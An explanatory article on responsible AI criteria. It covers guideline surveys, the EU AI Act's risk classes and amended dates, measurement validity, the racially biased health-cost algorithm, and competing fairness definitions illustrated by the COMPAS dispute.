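# Criteria for responsible AI: how fairness, transparency, explainability, consent and human oversight are defined, measured and applied

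## What responsible AI criteria are and where they come from

Responsible AI is the practice of designing, building and using artificial intelligence so that it does little harm and respects the values of the people it affects. Companies, governments and universities all use the phrase, usually alongside a list of principles, and the lists overlap heavily. They typically say that an AI system should treat people fairly, that its makers should disclose how they built it and what it is for, and that someone should be able to explain its decisions to the people affected. Those people should also have agreed to its use, and a human should be able to overrule it. Few people object to these principles in general, but it is hard for a bank or a hospital to decide whether a particular system meets them.

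Definitions of responsible AI do not help much in deciding whether a particular system is responsible. *A Systematic Review of Responsible Artificial Intelligence Principles and Practice* (2025), which draws on 553 papers, gives one of the fuller definitions: the design, development, deployment and adoption of systems that "minimize risks to people, society, and the environment" while staying in line with human values and social norms. Two people could accept this definition and still disagree about whether a system meets it, because it does not specify which risks count or whose values apply. Judging a system takes several further steps.

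### From a principle to a pass mark

A principle is a broad value without a test, such as "We lend fairly." A criterion is specific enough that a system can meet it or fail it, for instance that a bank should refuse creditworthy women no more often than creditworthy men. To check this, the bank needs a measure, which is a procedure that yields a number or a grade. It could estimate the shares of creditworthy women and creditworthy men it refused last year and calculate the difference. It also needs a threshold, the value at which the system passes or fails. For example, the bank might tolerate a gap of up to two percentage points.

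At each step the bank makes a choice that the meaning of "fair" does not determine. A colleague might define fairness as approving equal shares of the men and women who apply, a different criterion that can lead to the opposite verdict on the same system. The principle also gives no reason to prefer two points to five. There are many measures to choose from, and one catalogue lists 791.

Suppose the bank's system gives each applicant a score from 0 to 100, where a higher score means a higher estimated chance of default. The bank needs a cut-off to turn scores into decisions, and it picks 60. The system flags everyone who scores 60 or more, and the bank turns them down. Suppose also that 20 of 100 applicants would default if they got the loan, so the base rate is 20%. Each applicant then falls into one of four groups, depending on whether the system flags them and whether they would default.

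| | Would default | Would repay |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged and refused | 15 (right flags) | 10 (wrong flags) |
| Passed and approved | 5 (wrong passes) | 70 (right passes) |

Statisticians call correct flags true positives and wrong flags false positives. They call correct passes true negatives and wrong passes false negatives. "Positive" means only that the system reported what it was built to detect, which is bad news for the applicant.

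People often confuse two of the rates from this table. The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the system flags. Here the system flags 10 of the 80 people who would repay, so the rate is 12.5%. Precision is the share of flagged people who do have the outcome, which here is 15 out of 25, or 60%. The same ten mistakes affect both rates, but an applicant who knows she will repay cares about the false positive rate, while a loan officer who wants to know what share of refusals were justified cares about precision.

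If the bank raises the cut-off to 75, the system might flag only 12 people, 10 of whom would default. The false positive rate would drop to 2.5% and precision would rise to 83%, but the bank would lend to ten future defaulters instead of five. Unless the scores separate the two groups perfectly, any cut-off trades one kind of error against the other, and deciding which is worse requires a judgement about people's interests. A wrong flag in lending denies somebody a loan. In cancer screening, a wrong flag may cause a few weeks of anxiety, while a missed cancer may be fatal.

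In practice the bank could not fill in the top row of the table, because it never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. Any false positive rate for lending is therefore partly an estimate. A hospital has less of this problem because it can follow up the patients it flags.

### The guidelines and the people who counted them

The principles come from guidelines written mostly in the late 2010s. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 documents of ethical guidance on AI, 88% of them from after 2016. Private companies wrote 19 of the 84 and government agencies wrote 18. Twenty came from the United States and 14 from the United Kingdom, while no African or South American country had a document of its own.

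Jobin and her co-authors sorted the contents of the 84 documents under eleven headings. Transparency appeared in 73 documents, justice and fairness in 68, non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. No heading appeared in all the documents, and only these five appeared in more than half.

The headings are broad. "Transparency" included explainability, interpretability, communication and disclosure, among other terms, so the figure of 73 combines two criteria that can be met separately. Transparency in the narrow sense is the disclosure of information about a system, how it was made and how it is used. Explainability is the ability to give reasons for an output in terms that a particular person can understand. A bank could publish all its code without helping a refused applicant understand the decision, or give her a clear reason without publishing anything.

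In 2020, Fjeld and colleagues reviewed 36 prominent documents and grouped the 47 principles they found into eight themes: accountability, privacy, fairness and non-discrimination, safety and security, transparency and explainability, human control of technology, professional responsibility, and the promotion of human values. Human oversight is a separate theme here, under the name human control of technology, but it isn't one of Jobin's eleven headings.

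*Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues, 2025) compares ten such reviews from 2018 to 2024. The smallest covered six documents and the largest, by Corrêa and colleagues, covered 200. Fairness or justice is among the leading principles in nine of the ten reviews, and transparency in eight. Human control of technology is a leading principle in only one, or in four if autonomy is counted as human control.

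The similarity of the ten reviews' lists is weaker evidence that the world has converged on a set of values than it seems, because the reviews are not independent of one another. Some of the agreement comes from reviewers who adopted a set of headings and then found material to put under them. Laine and colleagues (2024), for example, sorted 54 terms from 93 articles on AI auditing into eight principles, then added sustainability, dignity and solidarity to match Jobin's eleven headings exactly, although none of the articles explicitly mentioned these three. Attard-Frost and colleagues (2023) settled on their four principles before they began to read.

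### Two recent counts from medicine

The newest tallies of responsible AI principles come from health care. In *What Is Responsible AI in Healthcare?*, Lee and colleagues (2026) screened 1,828 records, kept 24 and drew fourteen recurring principles from them. Transparency and explainability appeared in more than 90% of the publications, and fairness, accountability and safety each appeared in 70 to 90%. Few of the publications connected the principles to how a hospital or health system actually works.

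*Evaluation Frameworks for Clinical AI* (López Medina and colleagues, 2026) graded 46 medical AI evaluation frameworks against ten principles from UNESCO, the United Nations' education, science and culture organisation. Transparency and explainability reached 70%, and human oversight was the lowest of the ten at 24.4%.

The percentages are probably shares of the points available rather than shares of the frameworks. The reviewers gave a framework no points for a principle it left out, one point for an indirect mention and two for a direct one. Seventy per cent of 46 frameworks is 32.2, which is not a whole number, whereas 63 points out of 90 is exactly 70% and 22 out of 90 is 24.4%. (Ninety points would mean 45 frameworks at two points each, one fewer than the review includes.) On this reading, the second figure does not show how many frameworks deal with oversight, because eleven that mention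 it directly would earn the same score as twenty-two that mention it indirectly.

The scores also depend on the kinds of documents in the pool. Many of the 46 are reporting checklists, such as CONSORT-AI, which lists what researchers should disclose when they publish a clinical trial of an AI system. Because these checklists are about disclosure, they are almost certain to score high on transparency, and they may leave out oversight because it is outside their purpose. The pool even includes a simulation study of sample sizes and a manual on writing prompts for public health work. The low score for oversight still matters, because a hospital that relied on these frameworks would learn much more about how to document a system than about who should check it.

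### Consent, and the missing definition

Consent barely appears in any of these rankings. Jobin and colleagues filed it under freedom and autonomy, together with choice, liberty and empowerment. That heading appears in 34 of their 84 documents, but their discussion of consent itself cites seven. Fjeld and colleagues put it under privacy. Both choices make sense, because a patient exercises control over her treatment when she agrees to let an AI system read her scan, and over her data when she lets the hospital train a system on it. But because consent is split between two headings and is not the main topic of either, nobody can tell from the published rankings how much support it has.

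Reviewers keep finding the same values, but Lee and colleagues report that responsible AI has no universally agreed definition. Jobin and colleagues had already found that guidelines rarely define "responsibility" and that they assign it to very different parties, from developers and designers to institutions or a whole industry. At least one document would hold the AI itself accountable, much as one would a person.

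Jobin and colleagues found that the guidelines differ in how their writers interpret a principle, why they think it matters, which issues and actors they apply it to, and how they would put it into practice. On transparency, some writers want developers to disclose source code, others the uses of data or the limitations of the system, and a few the sums invested in AI. To improve transparency, data protection offices and non-profit organisations mostly propose audits, while technical fixes come mostly from companies.

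Much of this agreement probably comes from the broad wording of the principles. A company and a regulator can both endorse transparency even if the company means a help page and the regulator means access to internal records. If either spelled out its meaning, the other might not sign. The broad wording also hides conflicts between the principles. For example, Jobin and colleagues point out that developers need larger and more varied datasets to reduce bias, which conflicts with giving individuals more control over their data.

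Researchers disagree on whether responsible AI is a separate subject from ethical AI. Tahaei, Constantinides and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Literature Review of Human-Centered, Ethical, and Responsible AI*, gave the two a single definition and searched for both. *A Systematic Review of Responsible Artificial Intelligence Principles and Practice* left "ethical AI" and "trustworthy AI" out of its search terms because it considered them different lines of research.

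A count of mentions is therefore best treated as evidence of which principles guideline writers thought worth naming. If only six of 84 documents mention solidarity, for example, few organisations are likely to have a test for it. But a count does not show how much a principle matters. Jobin's tally gives a blog post from Unity Technologies, which makes video game software, the same weight as the guidelines of the European Commission's expert group. A count also does not show whether the writers meant the same thing by a principle, or whether any issuer kept its commitments.

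Researchers' priorities can also differ from the public's. Tahaei and colleagues reviewed 164 conference papers, which concentrate on governance, fairness and explainability, and suggest that ordinary users may care more about their safety and privacy.

### From guidelines to law: the EU AI Act

The European Union has gone furthest in turning such lists into binding duties. In 2019 the Commission's expert group published seven non-binding requirements for trustworthy AI, including human agency and oversight, transparency, and non-discrimination. The Commission proposed a law in 2021, and the EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. The guidelines disagreed about who is responsible, but the Act divides the duties mainly between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it.

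Those duties get stricter as risk rises. The European Parliament research service's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) describes four classes of risk under the Act. The Act prohibits practices in the highest class outright. High-risk systems come next and carry the strictest duties, including checks for bias, technical documentation and a design that allows human oversight. A third class carries only transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine. The Act leaves everything else, which poses minimal risk, unregulated. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, including the large language models behind chatbots, and its rules depend on the models' capabilities.

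A system can count as high-risk if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, as with AI in a medical device, or if its use is on a list that covers fields such as employment, education, migration, biometrics and access to essential services. The trade association Leaseurope notes in *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) that systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, so the bank's loan score belongs on the list.

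The timetable changed in 2026, largely because the technical standards that providers were supposed to follow were late. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed the rules for listed high-risk uses by sixteen months and those for AI in regulated products by a year. It left the dates for most transparency duties unchanged, as the law firm Steptoe explains in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*.

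| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most transparency duties |
| 2 December 2026 | New prohibitions on AI that produces child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent; the duty to mark AI-generated content, for systems already on the market before August 2026 |
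| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the listed uses |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products |

Sources differ on when the EU adopted the amendment. The Parliament's research service gives 29 May 2026. The Official Journal, which is the authoritative record, dates the Parliament's position to 16 June and the Council's decision to 29 June. The two presidents signed the regulation on 8 July, and it entered into force on 27 July, three days after publication.

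The dates matter more than usual because the Act treats older systems differently. Under the amended text, the high-risk rules apply to the operator of a high-risk system already in use before the relevant date only if the system's design changes significantly afterwards. A bank that introduces its loan score in November 2027 and never changes the design can keep using it without meeting those rules. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

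## How a principle is turned into a measurement

The bank with the loan score had to choose a criterion, a measure and a threshold. The full sequence has two more steps. After choosing a criterion, the bank has to pick something observable to stand for it, and at the end it has to decide what happens to a system that fails. Careful work at later steps usually doesn't correct a mistake made at an earlier one.

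### The five steps and how they go wrong

People often skip the first step, which is to define fairness. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024) observe in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* that machine learning researchers tend to jump from a broad concept straight to a test, with little or no attempt to define the concept. Two teams can then argue about the mathematics when they actually disagree about what fairness requires.

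The second step is hard because the thing being measured often can't be observed directly, such as a defendant's risk of committing another crime. COMPAS, a risk score used in the US justice system, relies on whether police arrest the person again within two years, which courts can look up. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) points out that police arrest some innocent people and miss many offenders. Arrest records therefore reflect the behavior of police as well as defendants, and if police target Black people, the scores will be biased against them.

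A measurement can be wrong even when the property it is meant to measure is sensible. Britain's Universal Credit system used claimants' income, which is a reasonable basis for a welfare benefit, but it added up wages over one-month periods counted from the date of the claim. If someone was paid £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April, both payments could fall in the same period. The system would then cut her benefit as if she earned £2,000 a month.

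Thresholds are often missing or vague. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025), who compiled the catalogue of 791 measures in *Measuring What Matters*, found researchers who wrote that a good explanation should be "stable" without specifying how much it may vary. Where no threshold exists, practitioners tend to borrow a rule of thumb, such as the US employment guideline that no group's selection rate should fall below 80% of the highest group's.

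The last step is deciding what to do about a bad score. Many US school districts rate teachers with value-added models, which estimate a teacher's effect from changes in pupils' test results. This rough estimate might be good enough to prompt a classroom visit, but districts have used it to decide who keeps their job, often without any way for teachers to contest the score. Some schools responded by teaching to the test.

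### Reliability and construct validity

Psychologists, education researchers and political scientists have long had to measure things they cannot see, such as intelligence or ideology. They check these measurements for reliability, the degree to which repeated measurements of the same thing agree, and construct validity, the degree to which a measure captures the concept it is named after. Random error reduces reliability, while systematic error reduces validity. For example, a bathroom scale that always reads three kilos too high is reliable but wrong. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies this distinction to language models that grade other models' answers.

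Jacobs and Wallach illustrate poor reliability with a respected New York teacher of over 26 years' experience, whose value-added score was 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. His teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much. Comparing repeated scores tests reliability only if the thing measured has stayed the same, so an auditor who gets two different scores for an AI system first has to find out whether the provider updated it in between.

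They divide construct validity into seven aspects:

| Aspect | Question | Example of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the results look plausible? | A teacher's score leaps from 6 to 96 |
| Content validity | Does the measure cover the whole concept and nothing else? | Income alone misses the wealth and education that contribute to social status |
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with sound measures of the same concept? | A teacher with excellent reviews from her principal, colleagues and parents gets a low score |
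| Discriminant validity | Does it pick up a different concept by accident? | A score for medical need also reflects access to care |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict related facts that did not go into it? | Patients with equal predicted costs differ in health |
| Hypothesis validity | Does it support well-founded claims about the concept? | Students from rich families count as low-status because they earn little, yet are unusually healthy |
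| Consequential validity | What happens when people act on it? | Schools teach to the test |

Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree, which people have to argue for with evidence, so no measure simply passes or fails this list. Agreement with other measures is weak evidence if they all share the same flaw. COMPAS scores, for example, would probably agree with those of other risk tools, but those tools may also treat arrests as crimes.

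Machine learning models are usually tested on data they have not seen before. This test measures how well a model predicts its target, but it does not check whether the target is the right thing to predict.

### A worked case: spending as a stand-in for medical need

US health systems run care management programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to find suitable patients. By industry estimates, such tools score roughly 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines one of the most widely used.

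The study used the software's inputs, its scores and patients' later health records from a large academic hospital. The sample covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

The aim was to help the patients who would benefit most. Health systems assumed these were the patients with the greatest medical needs, and the software's developer used cost to represent need. The software used one year's insurance claims, including past spending, to predict each patient's total medical costs for the next year. It did not use race as an input.

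The software did well at predicting cost, which was its target. At the median risk score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. A simple headcount would also have been reassuring, since Black patients made up about 12% of the sample and nearly 18% of the patients the software automatically identified.

Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem by comparing the health of patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8, so a Black patient had to be considerably sicker to get the same score. Measurements of blood pressure, blood sugar and cholesterol, and tests for kidney failure and anaemia, also showed that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score.

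This happened because annual health spending was $1,801 lower for Black patients than for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. All the patients had insurance, so lack of cover was not the cause. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several possible causes, including difficulty getting to appointments, low trust in the health system and differences in how doctors treat Black patients. Whatever the causes, an accurate prediction of cost would underestimate Black patients' needs.

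To measure how much the choice of target mattered, they trained three new models in the same way on two-thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. The first predicted total costs, the second only the avoidable costs of emergency visits and hospital stays, and the third the number of chronic conditions that would flare up. The table describes the patients at or above the 97th percentile of each model's scores.

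| What the model predicted | Black patients in the group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the target almost doubled the share of Black patients, to 26.7%, and the selected group accounted for more of the illness and somewhat less of the spending. The study's best-known figure is a larger rise, from 17.7% to 46.5% of the patients automatically identified, but it comes from a simulation. The researchers replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally ill. They based these swaps on the conditions patients turned out to have, which a hospital can't know in advance, so the 26.7% is a better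 guide to what a new target can achieve in practice.

Doctors' judgement corrected very little. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random within each band of risk scores. The difference could easily be due to chance.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and found the same bias. At equal risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. The manufacturer then worked with the researchers on a new target that combined health with cost, which cut the excess to 7,758, an 84% reduction.

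The new targets also have weaknesses. A condition enters the records only after a doctor diagnoses it, so a count of conditions may still understate illness among people who rarely see a doctor. The count also measures need, whereas the programme was meant to find the patients who would benefit. The assumption that the sickest patients benefit most was untested in both the old and new versions.

### What 791 measures cover

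The health-care study examined one measure closely, whereas Rismani and colleagues set out to survey the full range. They searched the ACM and IEEE computing libraries for peer-reviewed papers that measure how well an AI system follows any of Jobin's eleven principles, then followed up references and asked three experts for suggestions. Of the 1,618 papers they screened, 257 qualified, and these yielded the 791 measures. For each measure, the team recorded the principle, the part of the system it assesses and the harm it might help to detect.

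Fairness accounts for 46.4% of the measures, transparency for 21.1%, privacy for 14.2% and trust for 10.6%. The other seven principles share about a tenth. The team's companion paper, *Responsible AI measures dataset for ethics evaluation of AI systems* (2025), gives 45.0% for fairness and 20.5% for transparency, probably because it counts a measure once for each principle it serves. Human oversight has no figure because it is not one of Jobin's headings. *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (McCormack and Bendechache, 2024) used the European Commission's seven requirements, which include oversight, and also found that only fairness had well-developed measures.

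Most measures concern the technology rather than the people using it. About 57.3% assess the model, 42.6% assess its output, and 25.4% assess the interaction between the user and the output. These figures overlap because a measure can fall into more than one class. The imbalance matters because a hospital with an accurate model could still harm patients if its doctors misread the scores.

Only 213 of the measures, or 26.9%, had an explicit standard for interpreting the result, and few of the papers behind those 213 discussed where a threshold should lie. Rismani and colleagues accept that thresholds depend on the setting, so a music app and a parole board could not use the same one. That is a fair reason not to propose a universal cut-off, but it means that whoever runs the test chooses the threshold, and that person may also want the system to pass.

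They also found no case in which anyone had traced a measurement of a single component, such as a dataset or a model, to a harm that users later experienced. The claim that a better score leads to less harm was therefore mostly an assumption in this literature, though the measures may still be useful.

The database search stopped at August 2023, so the catalogue misses most of the work on chatbots and AI agents. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a later review with almost the same title, fills part of that gap. It examined 445 conference articles on tests for language models and recommended better practices for establishing the tests' construct validity.

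### When a score cannot mean what it seems to

A measure can also fail for purely mathematical reasons. *The Quest for Reliable Metrics of Responsible AI* (Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues, 2025) summarises several years of work on fairness in recommender systems, the software that suggests products, songs or jobs. Fairness here often means that every item gets its share of users' attention. Researchers have used more than 30 measures of fairness in recommender systems, and some have serious mathematical flaws.

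The team's earlier study, *Evaluation Measures of Individual Item Fairness for Recommender Systems* (2023), gives an example using a version of the Gini index, a statistic economists use to measure income inequality. In theory the score runs from 0, when all items get equal exposure, to 1, when one item gets all the exposure. Suppose a site has three items and two users, and shows each user a ranked list of all three items. People pay more attention to the top of a list, so first place counts as 1 unit of exposure, second as about 0.63 and third as 0.5.

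The least fair option is to show both users the same order. The items then get 2, 1.26 and 1 units, and the Gini score is 0.156. The fairest is to reverse the order for the second user, which gives the items 1.5, 1.26 and 1.5 units and a score of 0.037. A developer who saw a score of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1 would probably think the system was close to perfectly fair, when it would be almost as unfair as possible.

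The remedy is to rescale the score so that 0 and 1 match the best and worst results the system could produce, which would turn 0.15 into about 0.95. With two users and three items, finding those extremes means checking only 36 arrangements. But a shop with thousands of products cannot try every arrangement, and the researchers know of no formula for this measure's extremes. The range of possible scores also depends on the numbers of users, items and places in the list, so scores from different datasets may not be comparable.

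A measure based on entropy, which captures how evenly exposure is spread, cannot be calculated when the system never recommends some item, because it requires the logarithm of zero. This happens often with real data. Some other measures stay close to their fairest value whatever the system does. Rampisela and colleagues therefore recommend that anyone who proposes a measure establish which inputs break it, what range it has, what produces its extreme values, how sensitive it is and whether it duplicates an existing one. These checks take little effort and are worth doing, but a measure could pass all of them and still have poor construct validity.

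### Whether to score values at all

These failures might suggest that nobody should put numbers on ethical values. Jacobs and Wallach do not go that far, but their arguments make up much of the case for that conclusion. People have disagreed about fairness for millennia, and any formula has to adopt one view of it. The formulas that computer scientists favour compare groups within a single system, so they ignore past injustice and anything else outside it. Technical language also makes that choice harder to follow for the people it affects most. Buyers may stop asking questions about a system once it is labelled "fair".

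The usual argument for measurement is that nobody can enforce a duty without being able to tell whether a company has met it. Rismani and colleagues compare AI with cars, which must meet crash safety and exhaust emissions standards before they go on sale. McCormack and Bendechache report a similar complaint about the European Commission's draft AI Act, which critics said contained no assessment criteria and left businesses to assess themselves. The Act does require providers of high-risk systems to document their metrics and explain why they are appropriate, which at least gives a regulator something to challenge.

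Enforcing a principle requires a test, but the test need not be a score. A regulator can check whether a bank told an applicant why it refused her without scoring the bank's transparency. For other duties there is no real alternative to counting. Researchers found the racial bias in the health-care software by counting patients' illnesses as well as the dollars spent on their care. Checking the software's inputs for race would not have revealed the bias, because race was not one of them.

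The objection is much stronger against relying on a single number, or using a number for a purpose nobody has checked. Jacobs and Wallach propose not using a measurement where the consequences would compromise values people want to uphold. By that rule, a hospital could keep predicting costs to plan its budget but should not use those predictions to decide which patients get extra care.

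## Fairness: the competing definitions and the arithmetic that divides them

A bank that wants to lend fairly can choose from dozens of definitions of fairness. Most of the debate concerns seven of them, and the same decisions can be fair under one and unfair under another. When two groups repay loans at different rates, several of these definitions also conflict mathematically, so a bank that satisfies one usually has to violate another.

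Suppose the bank receives 1,000 applications each from groups A and B. In group A, 50% of applicants would default, compared with 20% in group B. (Real default rates are much lower, but round numbers make the arithmetic easier.) The system catches 60% of the future defaulters in each group, and its precision is 75% in each.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, would default | 300 | 120 |
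| Flagged, would repay | 100 | 40 |
| Passed, would default | 200 | 80 |
| Passed, would repay | 400 | 760 |

### Five definitions that compare groups

Five of the seven definitions require some rate to be the same in both groups. In the table below, P(flag given repay) is the probability that the system flags someone who would repay, or the false positive rate.

| Definition | What must be equal | Group A | Group B |
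|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | P(flag) | 40% | 16% |
| Equal opportunity | P(approval given repay) | 80% | 95% |
| Equalised odds | P(flag given default) and P(flag given repay) | 60% and 20% | 60% and 5% |
| Equal precision | P(default given flag) | 75% | 75% |
| Calibration | P(default given score s), for every score s | depends on the scores | depends on the scores |

Under demographic parity, people's chances should not depend on their group, even if the groups' records differ. US hiring guidelines also compare groups' selection rates, as a ratio. Demographic parity does not measure whether the bank picks the right people. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, point out that a lender could satisfy it by accepting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified ones from the other. A system that never made a mistake would violate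 it, because it would flag 500 people in group A and 200 in group B.

Hardt and his co-authors proposed equal opportunity instead. People who merit a benefit should have the same chance of getting it whichever group they belong to, so applicants who would repay should be equally likely to get a loan. The bank fails this test. But if a flag brought help instead of a refusal, as in the health-care programme, the people who merit the benefit would be those with the outcome. The system flags 60% of them in each group, so the same counts would pass. Equal opportunity also doesn't limit how differently the bank treats people who would default.

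Equalised odds requires that applicants who would behave the same way, whether they would repay or default, face the same risk of a wrong decision in every group. Hardt and colleagues argue that this shifts the burden of poor predictions from the disadvantaged group to the lender, who then has a reason to collect better data. A system that predicts perfectly always meets the definition. However, the definition assumes that the record of who defaulted is accurate, and it allows flagged applicants in different groups to have different default rates.

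Equal precision, also called predictive parity, requires flagged applicants to default at the same rate in both groups. A loan officer can then treat a flag as equally strong evidence in either group. The bank's system meets this requirement, but equal precision does not account for applicants the system did not flag. Among those applicants, 33% of group A would default (200 of 600), compared with 9.5% of group B (80 of 840). Equal precision also leaves out the share of reliable borrowers the bank turns away, which is four times as high in group A.

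Calibration extends the idea to every value of the score. In its strict version, if the system gives some applicants a 30% chance of default, then 30% of them should default in each group. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) explains that without this, a decision-maker would have an incentive to treat people with the same score differently according to their group. But even a very crude score can be calibrated. If 50% of group A and 20% of group B default, a bank that gave every applicant their group's rate as a score would be perfectly calibrated, although it had learned nothing about any individual applicant.

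A calibrated score does not guarantee equal precision either. If the flagged people in group A mostly score around 90% and those in group B around 65%, a flag is stronger evidence in group A. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) describes a method for using calibrated scores to make decisions with equal precision. If the scores are off by up to three percentage points, the precision of those decisions differs between the groups by at most six points.

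### Individual and counterfactual fairness

These five definitions use only each person's group, outcome and score or decision. Hardt and colleagues prove that this information is not always enough to distinguish a system that seems fair from one that does not, because different causes can produce identical figures. The remaining two definitions concern individuals.

Hiding people's group from the system is the simplest way to try to treat individuals alike, but it rarely works because other inputs can reveal the group. A postcode, for example, may be a good guide to ethnicity.

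Individual fairness requires a system to treat similar people similarly. Dwork and colleagues, who proposed it in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011), write the condition as

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here d(x, y) is the distance between two applicants on a scale from 0 to 1, M(x) and M(y) are their chances of each decision, and D is the difference between those chances. If two applicants are 0.1 apart and one has a 30% chance of refusal, the other's chance must be between 20% and 40%.

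*The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) connects this with Aristotle's idea of justice as consistency. But somebody has to define the distance. If the bank counts two applicants as similar when they have similar incomes, it has decided that the causes of low income do not matter. *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (2021) mentions a human arbiter as an alternative, but then the bank has to decide whose judgement to trust. The condition also barely constrains how the bank treats people who are far apart, so two groups with very different records can get very different results.

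Counterfactual fairness compares a person with herself. The bank should make the same decision about an applicant as it would have made if she had belonged to the other group. For a woman in group A, the formula is

P(flag if she were in A) = P(flag if she were in B)

where both probabilities start from what the bank knows about her now. The moral idea is that her group should not have caused her refusal. *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) describes this as treating a person as similar to her "counterfactual self".

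Changing only the group recorded on her form is not enough, because belonging to a different group might also have changed her school, neighbourhood or salary. The bank needs a causal model of these effects, which it cannot confirm from loan data alone. It also has to decide which effects are unfair. Someone who thinks salary is a legitimate reason to refuse a loan may accept a decision that changes when the group changes. The bank cannot tell from the counts for groups A and B whether the system meets either of these individual definitions.

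### The dispute over COMPAS

The best-known clash between definitions concerns COMPAS, a risk score used for defendants in the US. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the score was biased against Black defendants. Its reporters obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, which used them mainly to decide whom to release before trial. They then searched public records for new arrests within two years. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, they counted every medium or high score as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

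| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People in the analysis | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a medium or high score. Among people who did reoffend, white defendants were much more likely than Black defendants to have a low score.

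Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied that its scores satisfied predictive parity, meaning equal precision across groups. Its *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion of racial bias. ProPublica's own figures support Northpointe's point about precision, which was slightly higher for Black defendants. The two sides also argued about methods, and ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* defends including people with less than two years of records in one test of accuracy. But they disagreed mainly about which definition of fairness to use, since ProPublica was in effect testing equalised odds while Northpointe was testing predictive parity.

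ProPublica matched people by name and date of birth, and found errors in 3.75% of a sample of 400 cases. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, later found that ProPublica had kept too many reoffenders in its two-year files, which inflated the base rates and precision. This affects the false positive rates less, because they are calculated only from people who did not reoffend.

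### Why both sides could be right

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that the two definitions conflict whenever base rates differ. The argument uses only the four counts for each group. Let p be the base rate, PPV the positive predictive value (precision), and FPR and FNR the false positive and false negative rates.

1. In a group of N people, pN have the outcome. The system misses a share FNR of them, so it makes pN × (1 − FNR) right flags.
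2. Precision fixes the ratio of wrong flags to right ones at (1 − PPV)/PPV. At 75% precision, there is one wrong flag for every three right ones.
3. Multiplying these gives the number of wrong flags. To get the false positive rate, divide by the (1 − p)N people without the outcome.

The N cancels, leaving

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

In the bank's case, the last two factors are 1/3 and 0.6 for both groups, and their product is 0.2. The first factor is 1 for group A (0.5/0.5) and 0.25 for group B (0.2/0.8). The false positive rates must therefore be 20% for group A and 5% for group B. The bank can remove this gap by rewriting its software only if it changes the precision or the false negative rate of at least one group.

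The same identity applies to COMPAS but explains only part of the disparity. If precision and false negative rates had been equal across the two groups, the difference in base rates would have made the false positive rate for Black defendants about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. The actual ratio was 1.9, mainly because COMPAS flagged a larger share of Black reoffenders than of white ones. Any score with equal precision would have produced some gap, but not necessarily one that large.

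The bank could equalise precision and false positive rates by accepting unequal false negative rates. To bring group A's false positive rate down to 5% at 75% precision, it could catch only 75 of the 500 future defaulters. For COMPAS, Chouldechova calculates that giving Black defendants the same precision and false positive rate as white defendants would mean missing about 70% of Black reoffenders. She suggests that it may sometimes be better to give up equal precision and equalise both error rates.

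Kleinberg and his co-authors reached a similar result for scores. They set three conditions: calibration within each group, the same average score in both groups for people with the outcome, and the same average score in both groups for people without it. They proved that a score can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the system can predict every outcome perfectly.

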